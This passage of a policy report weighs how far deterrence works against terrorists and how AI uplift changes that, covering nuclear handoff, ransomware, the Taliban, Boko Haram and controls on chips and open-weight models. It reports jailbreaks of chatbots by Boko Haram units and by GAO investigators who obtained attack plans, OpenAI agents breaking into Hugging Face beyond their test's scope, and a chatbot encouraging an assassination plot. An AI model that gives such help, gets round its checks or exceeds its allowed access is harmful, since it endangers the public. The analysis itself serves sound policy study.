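This argument is persuasive for deliberate transfers. Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample, and if we treat it as random, the true rate could be as low as about 86 per cent. But a nuclear explosion would prompt a far larger investigation than any of those attacks did. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press, adds that investigators usually find culprits through intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, so they would not have to rely on matching radioactive debris to a reactor.

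Theft is a more serious problem for the argument. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) objects that few people expected a sane government to hand over a bomb. A group might instead steal some of the world's 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium and build a crude weapon. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, notes that the supplier could also be an individual, such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

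A reader asked Press whether a government might blame a rogue part of its own security forces for handing over a bomb. Press replied that no sane leader would bet his life on his enemies believing that excuse. He accepted that a rogue commander might get a bomb if a regime collapsed, but said the study did not cover that danger. A bomb from a failed state might still be traceable to that country, but the threat of retaliation could not have prevented the transfer, because no leader would have decided to make it.

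Leah also cites the political scientist Graham Allison, who asked whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones. That expectation might make a careless government spend more on guards and locks, but a collapsing government that wanted to do the same might have nobody to pay the guards.

### Why software is different

The argument about nuclear weapons depends on how hard they are to make and to move. Software differs on almost every point.

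| | Nuclear weapon | Harmful software |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have made it? | A few states | States, companies, criminals and hobbyists |
| Does the user need a supplier's consent? | Yes, except after a theft | No, once someone has published or leaked it |
| Would the owner notice a theft? | More likely, because something is missing | Perhaps not, because the original is still there |
| Does identifying the maker reveal a sponsor? | Often | Usually not |

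In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool the American National Security Agency had developed to break into Windows computers. A month later, WannaCry used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. In June, NotPetya used it too, causing damage that American officials estimated at around $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The United States had built the tool but sponsored neither attack, and nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

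Investigators could still identify the attackers. Lieber and Press's finding that more harmful attacks are traced more often may therefore apply to software, although both of these attackers were governments, not small groups. However, the inference from a weapon to its supplier does not apply. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show this even more clearly. Everyone may know which company made a model without knowing who helped a particular user. Threatening the company's government might encourage it to regulate what companies release, but the government could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

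When a state gives hackers money, training or servers, spies and investigators can discover the relationship. A state can also protect hackers by not arresting them, which is often obvious.

### Russia and REvil

REvil was a ransomware gang with members in Russia. In 2021 it attacked the meat company JBS and then the software supplier Kaseya, and the Kaseya attack disrupted up to 1,500 businesses. President Biden told President Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against such gangs and would take action itself if necessary. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members at the Americans' request.

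The raids showed that Russia could act against the hackers it hosted when it chose to. They are weaker evidence that American pressure worked. An operation by several countries had already forced REvil offline in October 2021, so Russia gave up little by arresting its members. Russia was also massing troops near Ukraine, and may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose if relations broke down. Cooperation largely ended after the invasion in February 2022. Russian courts convicted eight men, and released four of them in June 2025 because of the time they had already spent in custody.

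A host state that is rewarded for each arrest, with money or goodwill, has a reason to leave some criminals free to arrest later. Russia has not arrested LockBit's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev.

### When the group becomes the government

An armed group that takes over a country gains a known location, tax revenue and borders that its neighbours can close. Like Olson's bandit who settles down, it should then have more reason to plan ahead. The Taliban are a test case because they governed most of Afghanistan until 2001, fought as insurgents for twenty years and returned to power in August 2021.

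The Taliban's first period in government is not encouraging. They refused to hand over Osama bin Laden after the attacks of 11 September, and lost power within months. But as insurgents they later showed that they could hold back. After the United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its troops, the Taliban largely stopped attacking American forces, while continuing to fight the Afghan government. Keeping that bargain took little patience, since it promised them the withdrawal they most wanted within fourteen months.

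Since 2021 the Taliban have shown that they can enforce unpopular decisions. After they banned opium poppies, the United Nations estimated that cultivation fell by 95 per cent in 2023. They have also acted against the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, which is their enemy. But UN monitors quoted by Amu TV said the Afghan Taliban had given the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), a separate group that attacks Pakistan, more freedom of movement and most of its advanced equipment, including rifles and night-vision devices. According to Afghanistan International's *Al-Qaida Indian Subcontinent Leaders Based In Kabul, Says UN Report* (2026), the monitors wrote in their February 2026 report that al-Qaeda also still had Taliban support.

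Afghanistan therefore seems more unwilling than unable to act against the TTP, though divisions among its leaders may also make action difficult. Dawn's *Kabul's claim of denying militants safe haven called into question* (2025) reports that the monitors found some senior Taliban increasingly saw the TTP as a liability, while others still supported it. The article also reports that border closures cost the Afghan economy about $1 million a day.

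Pakistan has also tried force. On 24 September 2026 it struck ten places in Afghanistan, its second round of strikes in four days (Shahzad, *What has turned the Afghan Taliban and Pakistan from partners to foes?*, 2026). It struck again a week later. Pakistan said it had killed 22 terrorists, while the Taliban said the strikes had killed nine people, including women and children (Reuters, *Pakistani airstrikes kill nine in Afghanistan, Taliban say*, 2026). Ruling a country has also given the Taliban more ways to hit back. In June their defence ministry announced air strikes on militant hideouts inside Pakistan (Reuters, *Afghan forces struck militant hideouts in Pakistan, Taliban says*, 2026).

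By late November there were signs the pressure might be working. In *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure*, Yousaf (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Taliban had detained some TTP members. The Taliban's supreme leader had also reportedly criticised fighters who left their areas to wage jihad without his permission. But one source admitted that the detentions might be "just an eyewash". Pakistani officials have a motive to present their policy as a success, yet even they could not tell whether the Taliban were sincere.

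Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) has so far been easier to influence. It grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, which broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, and it led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president of a ruined country that needed foreign money. During 2025 the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Syria and took HTS off its terrorist list. In November, Sharaa visited the White House and Syria joined the international coalition against the Islamic State. His government refrained from attacking Israel, despite hundreds of Israeli air strikes on Syria.

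Taking power may not have caused this restraint. HTS had governed Idlib province for years before it reached Damascus, and had fought both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda loyalists there. It may have won partly because it was already disciplined and pragmatic. Syria was also far too weak to fight Israel.

Sharaa wanted good relations, but his control over armed men was much less certain. In March 2025, fighters aligned with his government took part in massacres on the Syrian coast, where about 1,400 people died, most of them from the Alawite minority. In December, a member of the Syrian security forces killed two American soldiers and their interpreter near Palmyra. Punishing Sharaa for that attack would have made sense only if he could have prevented it.

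When an armed group takes power, outsiders have more to threaten it with and more to offer it, but the offers only work if the new rulers want them. In Syria, Sharaa wanted sanctions relief and investment, and changed his policies to get them. The Taliban have accepted years of isolation rather than give up their restrictions on women or break with their old allies.

### A duty that weak states cannot fulfil

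In 2004 the United Nations Security Council tried to make every state responsible for keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Resolution 1540, which is binding, forbids states to help such actors obtain these weapons. It also requires states to pass laws against this, to account for and protect related materials, and to control their borders and exports. The duty covers negligence as well as deliberate help.

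Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, expects such rules to do little to deter highly motivated terrorists. He thinks they can do more to deter the people, including officials, who supply, finance and transport what terrorists need. This fits the earlier finding that helpers are often less committed than attackers and have more to lose. But Morgan warns that such international efforts are always complex and unevenly effective.

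The unevenness is greatest in the weakest states. In some villages in eastern Congo, an armed group has run the only customs post. A government in that position can pass an export law, but it cannot send an inspector to enforce it. Threatening it with sanctions for failing to comply would raise C without raising e, which is the mistake Israel made in Lebanon. Because some states lack the means to comply, the resolution invites states with more resources to help them.

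Help can raise e directly. The United States has given Colombia and Mexico money and military assistance to fight drug cartels, although Nakao notes that experts dispute the results. Where it had little faith in the local authorities, as in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan's tribal areas, the United States attacked militants itself with drones. It did not need a capable host for these strikes, but it lost the host's local knowledge. Drones can be used only against people who have already been found, so they are little use against a lone attacker who has downloaded what he needs.

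## What does advanced AI give an actor that cannot plan?

People who care little about the future are hard to deter, but they have usually also been bad at long projects. They skip steps, lose interest or quarrel with the people they need. Governments could often tolerate being unable to deter them, because such people could manage at most an attack with a knife, a gun or a vehicle. An AI system can now do much of the planning for them, but it does not give them a career, a territory or a political cause that a government could threaten.

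AI could also undo deterrence that used to work. In the first example, a group with an even chance of success expected to gain 50 from an attack and lose 80, so it held back. If AI raised its chance of success to 90 per cent, it would expect to gain 90 and still lose 80, so it would attack.

### Ability and motive

The best-known version of the argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Killing a very large number of people takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks that few people have had both. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose and nothing obvious to gain. A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as he can, but he lacks the skill and discipline to do it with a disease.

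There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, posted bombs for nearly twenty years before the FBI caught him. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on defences against biological weapons, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. But neither man used a disease that spreads from person to person.

Amodei fears that AI will give a loner a virologist's skill without the life that usually gives virologists reasons for restraint. He compares the AI's help to technical support for a complicated repair, except that it would last for weeks or months. Unlike a manual, which gives everyone the same instructions, an AI model can work out what a particular user did wrong and suggest what to try next.

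### From ten possible attackers to a thousand

A small increase in the number of capable people can matter a great deal. Suppose that anyone who is both willing and able to carry out a catastrophic attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If there are N such people and they act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

| People willing and able | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in ten years |
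|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If 1,000 people want to carry out such an attack but only 10 know how, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. If AI gives the other 990 the skill, the risk rises to 63 per cent. A government that then deterred 900 of the 1,000 would still face a yearly risk of about 10 per cent, ten times the risk before AI. It would have to deter 990 to bring the risk back to about 1 per cent. A programme that worked as well as focused deterrence did in its randomised trials, where crime fell by 16 per cent, would reduce the risk only from 63 to 57 per cent.

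These numbers are invented, and real attackers do not act independently, since one success may inspire others and one arrest may deter them. The newly capable people may also be less likely to follow through than those who spent years learning the skill. Even if they were a tenth as likely to attack, though, the yearly risk would still be about 10 per cent.

### Would he have the patience?

Amodei considers this doubt that attackers would follow through the best objection to his argument, and says he has rarely seen it raised. Most people who commit such violence alone are disturbed and unpredictable. A project that takes months may need more patience than they have, even with an AI model guiding every step. Biological weapons also may not appeal to them, because a disease could infect its maker, is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and does not resemble the military-style fantasies that many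 violent people have.

Amodei replies that this would be a flimsy thing to rely on. People's motives change, and some ideological terrorists are very patient, such as the 11 September hijackers. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, one person who acts on it is enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years.

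Research on impatience only partly supports the objection. Ordinary offenders discount the future heavily, but the link between impatience and violence is weak, and many lone attackers hold on to their intentions for months.

AI may also reduce the patience a plot requires. In an earlier example, a 1.2 per cent risk of punishment was enough to keep a man with a yearly discount factor of 0.7 out of a four-year plot with a 5 per cent chance of success. Suppose AI shortens the plot to one year and triples the chance of success to 15 per cent. Stopping him would then take about an 11 per cent risk of the same punishment. For a perfectly patient man, the necessary risk would rise only from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. The impatient man's figure rises more steeply because the shorter plot also removes much of the delay that helped to deter him.

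For the most impatient people, a year is still far too long to wait. Someone with the annual discount factor of 0.022 estimated in Florida would value a success one year away at about 2 per cent of its worth today, but one a week away at 93 per cent. AI would therefore make him more dangerous mainly by helping him with attacks that can be prepared in days. That probably excludes biological weapons for now, because laboratory work takes time even with excellent advice.

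An actor that cannot plan could still carry out a cyberattack by handing the work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself. The actor would need only enough patience to wait for the agent to finish. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that agents can already find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and break in with very little human help. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, although OpenAI had not meant them to.

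### What Boko Haram did with chatbots

The most detailed evidence about an armed group's use of AI comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria that has split into two rival factions. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted with former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her that they had begun using AI years before. Juelich had by then worked on the group for almost a decade, and still needed a lot of time to win people's trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

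Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 people. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Before an attack, they asked about explosives, captured weapons and tactics, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter said that the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, but learned with the help of AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

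Both factions had set up units to question the chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the size of these units at five to twenty people. Islamic State operatives had trained members of its allied faction from about 2023, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. When a chatbot refused to answer, trained users generally got around the refusal or tried another chatbot.

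The study relies on what former members remember and choose to tell. It does not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and it contains no claim that AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Most of the use it describes dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI has remained conventional, according to HSToday.

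Boko Haram is also a poor example of an actor that cannot plan. It has fought the Nigerian state for well over a decade, and it has training camps and a chain of command. The interviews are good evidence that a determined organisation can make practical use of AI, but they do not show how much AI would help a man who could not keep three accomplices working together for a month.

AI might help a group whose members often die young. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Armed groups have usually depended on a few experienced people and lost much of their skill when those people died or went to prison. If a successor can ask a chatbot, killing a bomb-maker may set the group back less than it used to. The group's specialist units could also have the opposite effect from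 the one governments fear most, by keeping this capability with the leaders. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots and had to send their questions up to commanders, who are the people a government has the best chance of deterring or bargaining with.

### Plots by individuals

Plots by individuals are closer to Amodei's case. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal suspected of using AI to plan an attack on a school. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, reports that Indian investigators allege the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in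 Delhi learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT.

It is hard to tell from such cases how much difference AI made. Many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and a plotter who does the same may learn nothing he couldn't have found elsewhere. The 2025 attacks that Kempkey and colleagues mention include the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Both attackers had used AI while preparing, and each was the only person who died in his attack. The Las Vegas attacker was a serving special forces soldier, so he already had military training.

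Kempkey and colleagues cite a review from September 2025 that found no publicly known case in which generative AI had given terrorists an ability they would otherwise have struggled to obtain. The review is more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since then. The public record also leaves out people who gave up when a chatbot refused to help them and people whose chats the police never found.

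### Testing what the models will provide

In the spring of 2026, investigators working for the US Congress posed as ordinary users and asked four chatbots for help with terrorist attacks. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office released in November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced usable plans. Two were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electricity grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain. The investigators checked that the plans were feasible by doing further research, watching the proposed sites and interviewing experts.

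All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round these safeguards with common techniques. The information was not new, and the GAO's main concern was that chatbots could assemble it within hours instead of the weeks or months it might otherwise take. Someone without the patience for a month of research might still manage an afternoon of questions. But nobody tried to carry out the plans, and the GAO did not ask a second team to plan the same attacks without AI. Professional investigators may also be better at this kind of planning than a typical attacker.

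Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who have AI with similar people who do not. Most such studies concern biology, and their results depend heavily on whether participants had to write a plan or do the work.

| Study | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, published January 2024 | Plan a biological attack | No statistically significant improvement with AI |
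| Anthropic, 2025 | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% with only the internet |
| UK AI Security Institute, published December 2025 | Write a laboratory protocol for recreating a virus | Novices with AI almost five times as likely to write a feasible one |
| Active Site, summer 2025 | Carry out harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% with only the internet |

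The first three rows show how quickly AI's help with written plans improved. Amodei says that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its own models are, unless it hopes to encourage rules that would suit it better than its competitors.

The 153 participants in the laboratory trial had little experience, and hardly any of them finished the sequence, with or without AI. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pipetting and keeping cells alive are physical skills, and a person may follow good advice badly. The results make it less likely that the AI of 2025 could have given someone working alone the skills of a virologist.

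It is much weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026. Another RAND study, from December 2025, found that the models then available could guide users through the technical steps of developing a biological weapon. CSIS reports that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow scientific tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Amodei wrote in January that, without safeguards, models were probably approaching the ability to help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process. A person with such a degree already has more discipline than most disturbed loners, so this would widen the pool of capable people well before it included everyone.

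### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parts:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity of a success

Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in expected harm. If AI doubled the number of attempts, doubled their chance of success and made each success 50% more harmful, the expected harm would be six times as large. Different measures reduce different factors. A threat of punishment can only reduce the number of attempts. Better locks reduce the chance of success and may discourage some people from trying, while vaccines and hospitals reduce the harm from a successful attack.

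The three researchers then judged how likely each part was to increase, using the scale British intelligence analysts use to express uncertainty. On this scale "unlikely" means a chance of 25 to 35 per cent, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90. The table gives their judgements for the near term, then for the future as AI advances.

| Source of the increase | Attempts | Success | Severity |
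|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that spread from war zones | Unlikely, then unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI that helps to plan attacks | A realistic possibility, then likely | A realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI that helps groups to work together | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |

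They have moderate confidence in the first two rows and low confidence in the last, because nobody has yet seen AI bring about cooperation between groups that was impossible before. The ratings also don't measure the size of an effect. "Likely" means that the number of attempts will probably rise, whether by 1 per cent or by a factor of a hundred. The arithmetic of ten and a thousand attackers shows how much that difference matters, but there is not enough evidence to estimate the size of the rise.

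Another way to deal with an event that has not happened is to make falsifiable predictions about it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Juelich co-wrote and the Belfer Center published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that relies on AI may happen. A single attack could disprove some of them without confirming the reasoning behind the others.

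### Fewer people who might talk

A plot that needs several people is easier to discover. Suppose each accomplice has a 10 per cent chance of informing the police. With five accomplices, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. If AI can replace four of them, the chance falls to 10 per cent. An attacker who expects to gain 50 and would lose 200 if caught then faces an expected loss of 20 instead of 82, which is enough to change his decision.

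Kempkey and colleagues think AI differs from earlier sources of advice because a chatbot can adapt its advice to the plotter's circumstances without another person learning of the plot. A bomb-making manual cannot answer questions, and although a human mentor can, he may be an informant or the police may be listening.

But AI cannot replace everyone an attacker needs. In 2015, a French extremist named Grégoire Moutaux went to Ukraine and offered a soldier €16,000 for weapons and explosives to use in 15 attacks. The soldier told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in May 2016. A chatbot might have improved his plan, but he would still have needed someone to sell him the explosives.

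The accomplices AI replaces may be the less committed ones, whom a government could most easily deter. A scientist who fears prison can stop a plot by refusing to join it. If the attacker can get the same expertise from AI, he doesn't need the scientist, and deterring the scientist no longer helps prevent the attack.

AI may also take the place of friends. CSIS warns that a chatbot could act as a mentor or confidant to someone drifting towards violence, and could agree with his grievances for months. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his chatbot "girlfriend" that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth, and its replies encouraged him. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day with a loaded crossbow. Most lone attackers reveal something of their plans to people who know them, but if an attacker tells only a chatbot, his family and colleagues have less to notice.

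### Detection and attribution

Talking to a chatbot creates a record, unlike talking to a friend. A company that runs the model on its own computers can search conversations for signs of a plot, and the GAO's investigators had accounts suspended. Using such a chatbot may increase the risk of getting caught for someone who would otherwise have planned alone with a library book. Boko Haram's units dealt with this by moving between accounts, and a person who runs an open-weight model on his own computer does not send his questions to any company.

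CSIS expects AI to also help governments notice suspicious purchases and travel, follow money, and read far more online material than human analysts could. Terrorists often give themselves away online, so governments could detect some of the plots that AI has made easier to start.

Plotters are very rare, so even an accurate detection system can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning attacks, and that a system correctly identifies 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand will be guilty. This may be tolerable if the police only take a second look at the people flagged. If they arrest or harass them, they make it more likely that people who have done nothing will suffer, which weakens the assurance on which deterrence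 depends, as house demolitions in the wrong place did. CSIS also worries that officials may trust a computer's judgement even when the evidence is weak.

AI could make attacks easier or harder to attribute. Investigators often begin by asking who was capable of the attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI traced the spores to a single flask in an army laboratory, which limited the number of scientists it had to examine. If AI allowed thousands of people without laboratory jobs to do similar work, investigators could infer much less about the culprit from the skill involved. As the research on imperfect attribution showed, every additional plausible suspect makes it safer for the others to attack. CSIS mentions that terrorist groups have begun to use synthetic newsreaders in their videos, which removes a face and a voice that investigators might have recognised.

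AI could also help investigators connect evidence from many sources, and CSIS lists attribution among its uses. Whether attackers or investigators gain more may depend on the kind of attack. A bombing leaves fragments, camera footage and purchase records, and better analysis of these could make it easier to solve. A cyberattack may leave only code, which may reveal less about the attacker now that AI can write it for anyone.

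How much this matters for deterrence depends on the attacker. A ransomware gang that hopes to spend its money next year cares whether it can be identified, and so does a government that secretly helps an armed group. CSIS thinks that states such as Iran may give their allies AI-based help that is easy to deny, although fear of escalation would probably keep them from assisting a catastrophic attack. But an attacker who intends to die does not care who learns his name afterwards, and may want it known, so the loss of informants matters more in his case than any change in attribution.

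### Cheaper versions of familiar attacks

Many terrorism specialists expect AI to produce more attacks of the usual kind rather than new and much deadlier ones. CSIS describes most terrorist groups as conservative. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and may lead the police to its makers, whereas guns and ordinary bombs reliably kill people and get attention. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Broekaert and Clarke similarly criticise the assumption that whatever a new technology makes possible will transform terrorism.

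Lack of knowledge has often been less of an obstacle than people imagine. Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because plotters still had to obtain materials, build a device and avoid discovery. CSIS adds that many attacks fail because the attacker is frightened or inexperienced. A chatbot can tell an attacker what to do next, but he must still be calm enough to do it. CSIS therefore expects less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent.

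Groups that depend on a population also have a stake in the future that gives them a reason to avoid catastrophic weapons, with or without AI. An epidemic would kill their supporters along with their enemies, and even the Islamic State wanted to keep its supporters alive.

Even a modest improvement in attackers' abilities could lead to many deaths. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that raising the abilities of the least skilled may matter as much as giving new powers to the most skilled. He expects small groups to use cheap drones that choose their own targets, probably within a few years. Armies hesitate to use weapons that may hit the wrong person, but terrorists who attack crowds have less reason to. Fishman acknowledges that he has a commercial interest in such warnings, because his company sells safety services to AI developers. Still, Mexican cartels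 provide a precedent for rapid adoption. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of cartel drone attacks that rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reached 260 in the first half of 2023.

Slow adoption of AI so far is not very reassuring. Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda and its associates were neglecting social media. Three years later, the militants were using it in earnest. Cheaper versions of familiar attacks also need little preparation, so they suit impatient people best.

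The sceptics' case is weakest for people with no supporters to protect. CSIS itself sees a greater danger of mass-casualty attacks from cults and what the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who hate society in general and want it to collapse. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed despite its money and scientists, but a similar group today could ask an AI model why its weapons were not working.

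## How can AI misuse be prevented when the user cannot be deterred?

A cult that wants to end the world may ignore every threat a government can make, but it still needs an AI model, a computer to run it on and, for a biological attack, laboratory supplies. The companies that sell these things expect to stay in business, and courts can seize their property. A government that cannot deter the attacker may therefore be able to stop him by pressuring his suppliers, or by making his targets harder to harm.

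### Deterring states and disarming terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating states and terrorists differently. They expect powerful states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let its owner dominate the rest. States are vulnerable to this threat because they have data centres that rivals can hack or bomb, and leaders who want to survive. Terrorists are less predictable, so the plan is to limit what they can do, whatever they intend. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear missiles, while both tried to keep enriched uranium away from everyone else.

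The division is slightly too simple, because threats have restrained some armed groups. But controls on a weapon that could kill millions have to work against the few people no threat would stop.

Only a few companies can make the chips that the most powerful AI models need. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would have to report each resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. Its software could switch it off if it turned up in the wrong country, which would reduce smuggling but not end it.

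The case for tracking chips relies on a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is good evidence that a terrorist group could not train a leading model. But a group that gets hold of a trained model needs far fewer chips to run it than it would need to train one.

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model. Companies would let fewer employees access the weights, vet new staff more thoroughly, and get warnings about hackers from intelligence agencies. These measures are meant to keep out terrorists and stop employees who might leak a model on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers whom American companies need. They worry more about publication, because nobody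 can recall a model once it is public. They suggest an international ban on releasing models that are as capable as expert virologists.

AI services would also have their own safeguards. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check questions and answers, and ask customers who they are. A virologist who proved her identity and explained her work could get help that would be refused to an anonymous new user. Governments would test the safeguards because much of the weapons knowledge needed to do so is secret.

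| Measure | What it assumes | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | A dangerous model needs more chips than an attacker can get unnoticed | When a model of that ability runs on an ordinary computer |
| Protecting weights | Nobody with a comparable model publishes it | When one developer anywhere does |
| Safeguards in AI services | The attacker has to use a company's service | When he can run a comparable model himself |

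Hendrycks and colleagues expect every measure to have gaps, so they rely on combining several. If an AI service checks its customers, trains its model to refuse and monitors conversations, and each measure independently stops 80 per cent of attackers, then 8 of every 1,000 attackers would get through. In the earlier example, 1,000 willing and able people meant a 63 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, while 8 would mean about 0.8 per cent. No known programme of deterrence comes close to reducing risk by that much. But the calculation fails if attackers can download an equally capable model, because they then avoid all three measures.

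### How long would the controls last?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that terrorists might use AI to kill very large numbers of people, but argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that controls cannot keep a particular ability from them for long. A government can keep track of the few companies that try to train the world's best model, because doing so costs more every year. But once the best model can do something, building another model that can do it gets cheaper every year, and a terrorist who wants help with a known virus needs only a model that is good enough for that task.

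Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive as they became less effective. Some evidence suggests that AI is following this path. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the leading models' performance within a year.

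Toner instead proposes using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. Controls still help, because delaying the spread gives defenders more time. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether controls can hold indefinitely. Toner adds that many people who call for controls say, when pressed, that they want a delay of only a year or two.

A rough measure of the buffer is the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this for general ability. For hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on an index that combines several tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. This is between the scores of two OpenAI models,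 GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though some scores rely on only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Governments have made their own estimates of how far open models trail the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Another study, *How far behind are open models?*, analysed 17 sets of tests and separated tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

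| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
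| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests; secret tests | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |

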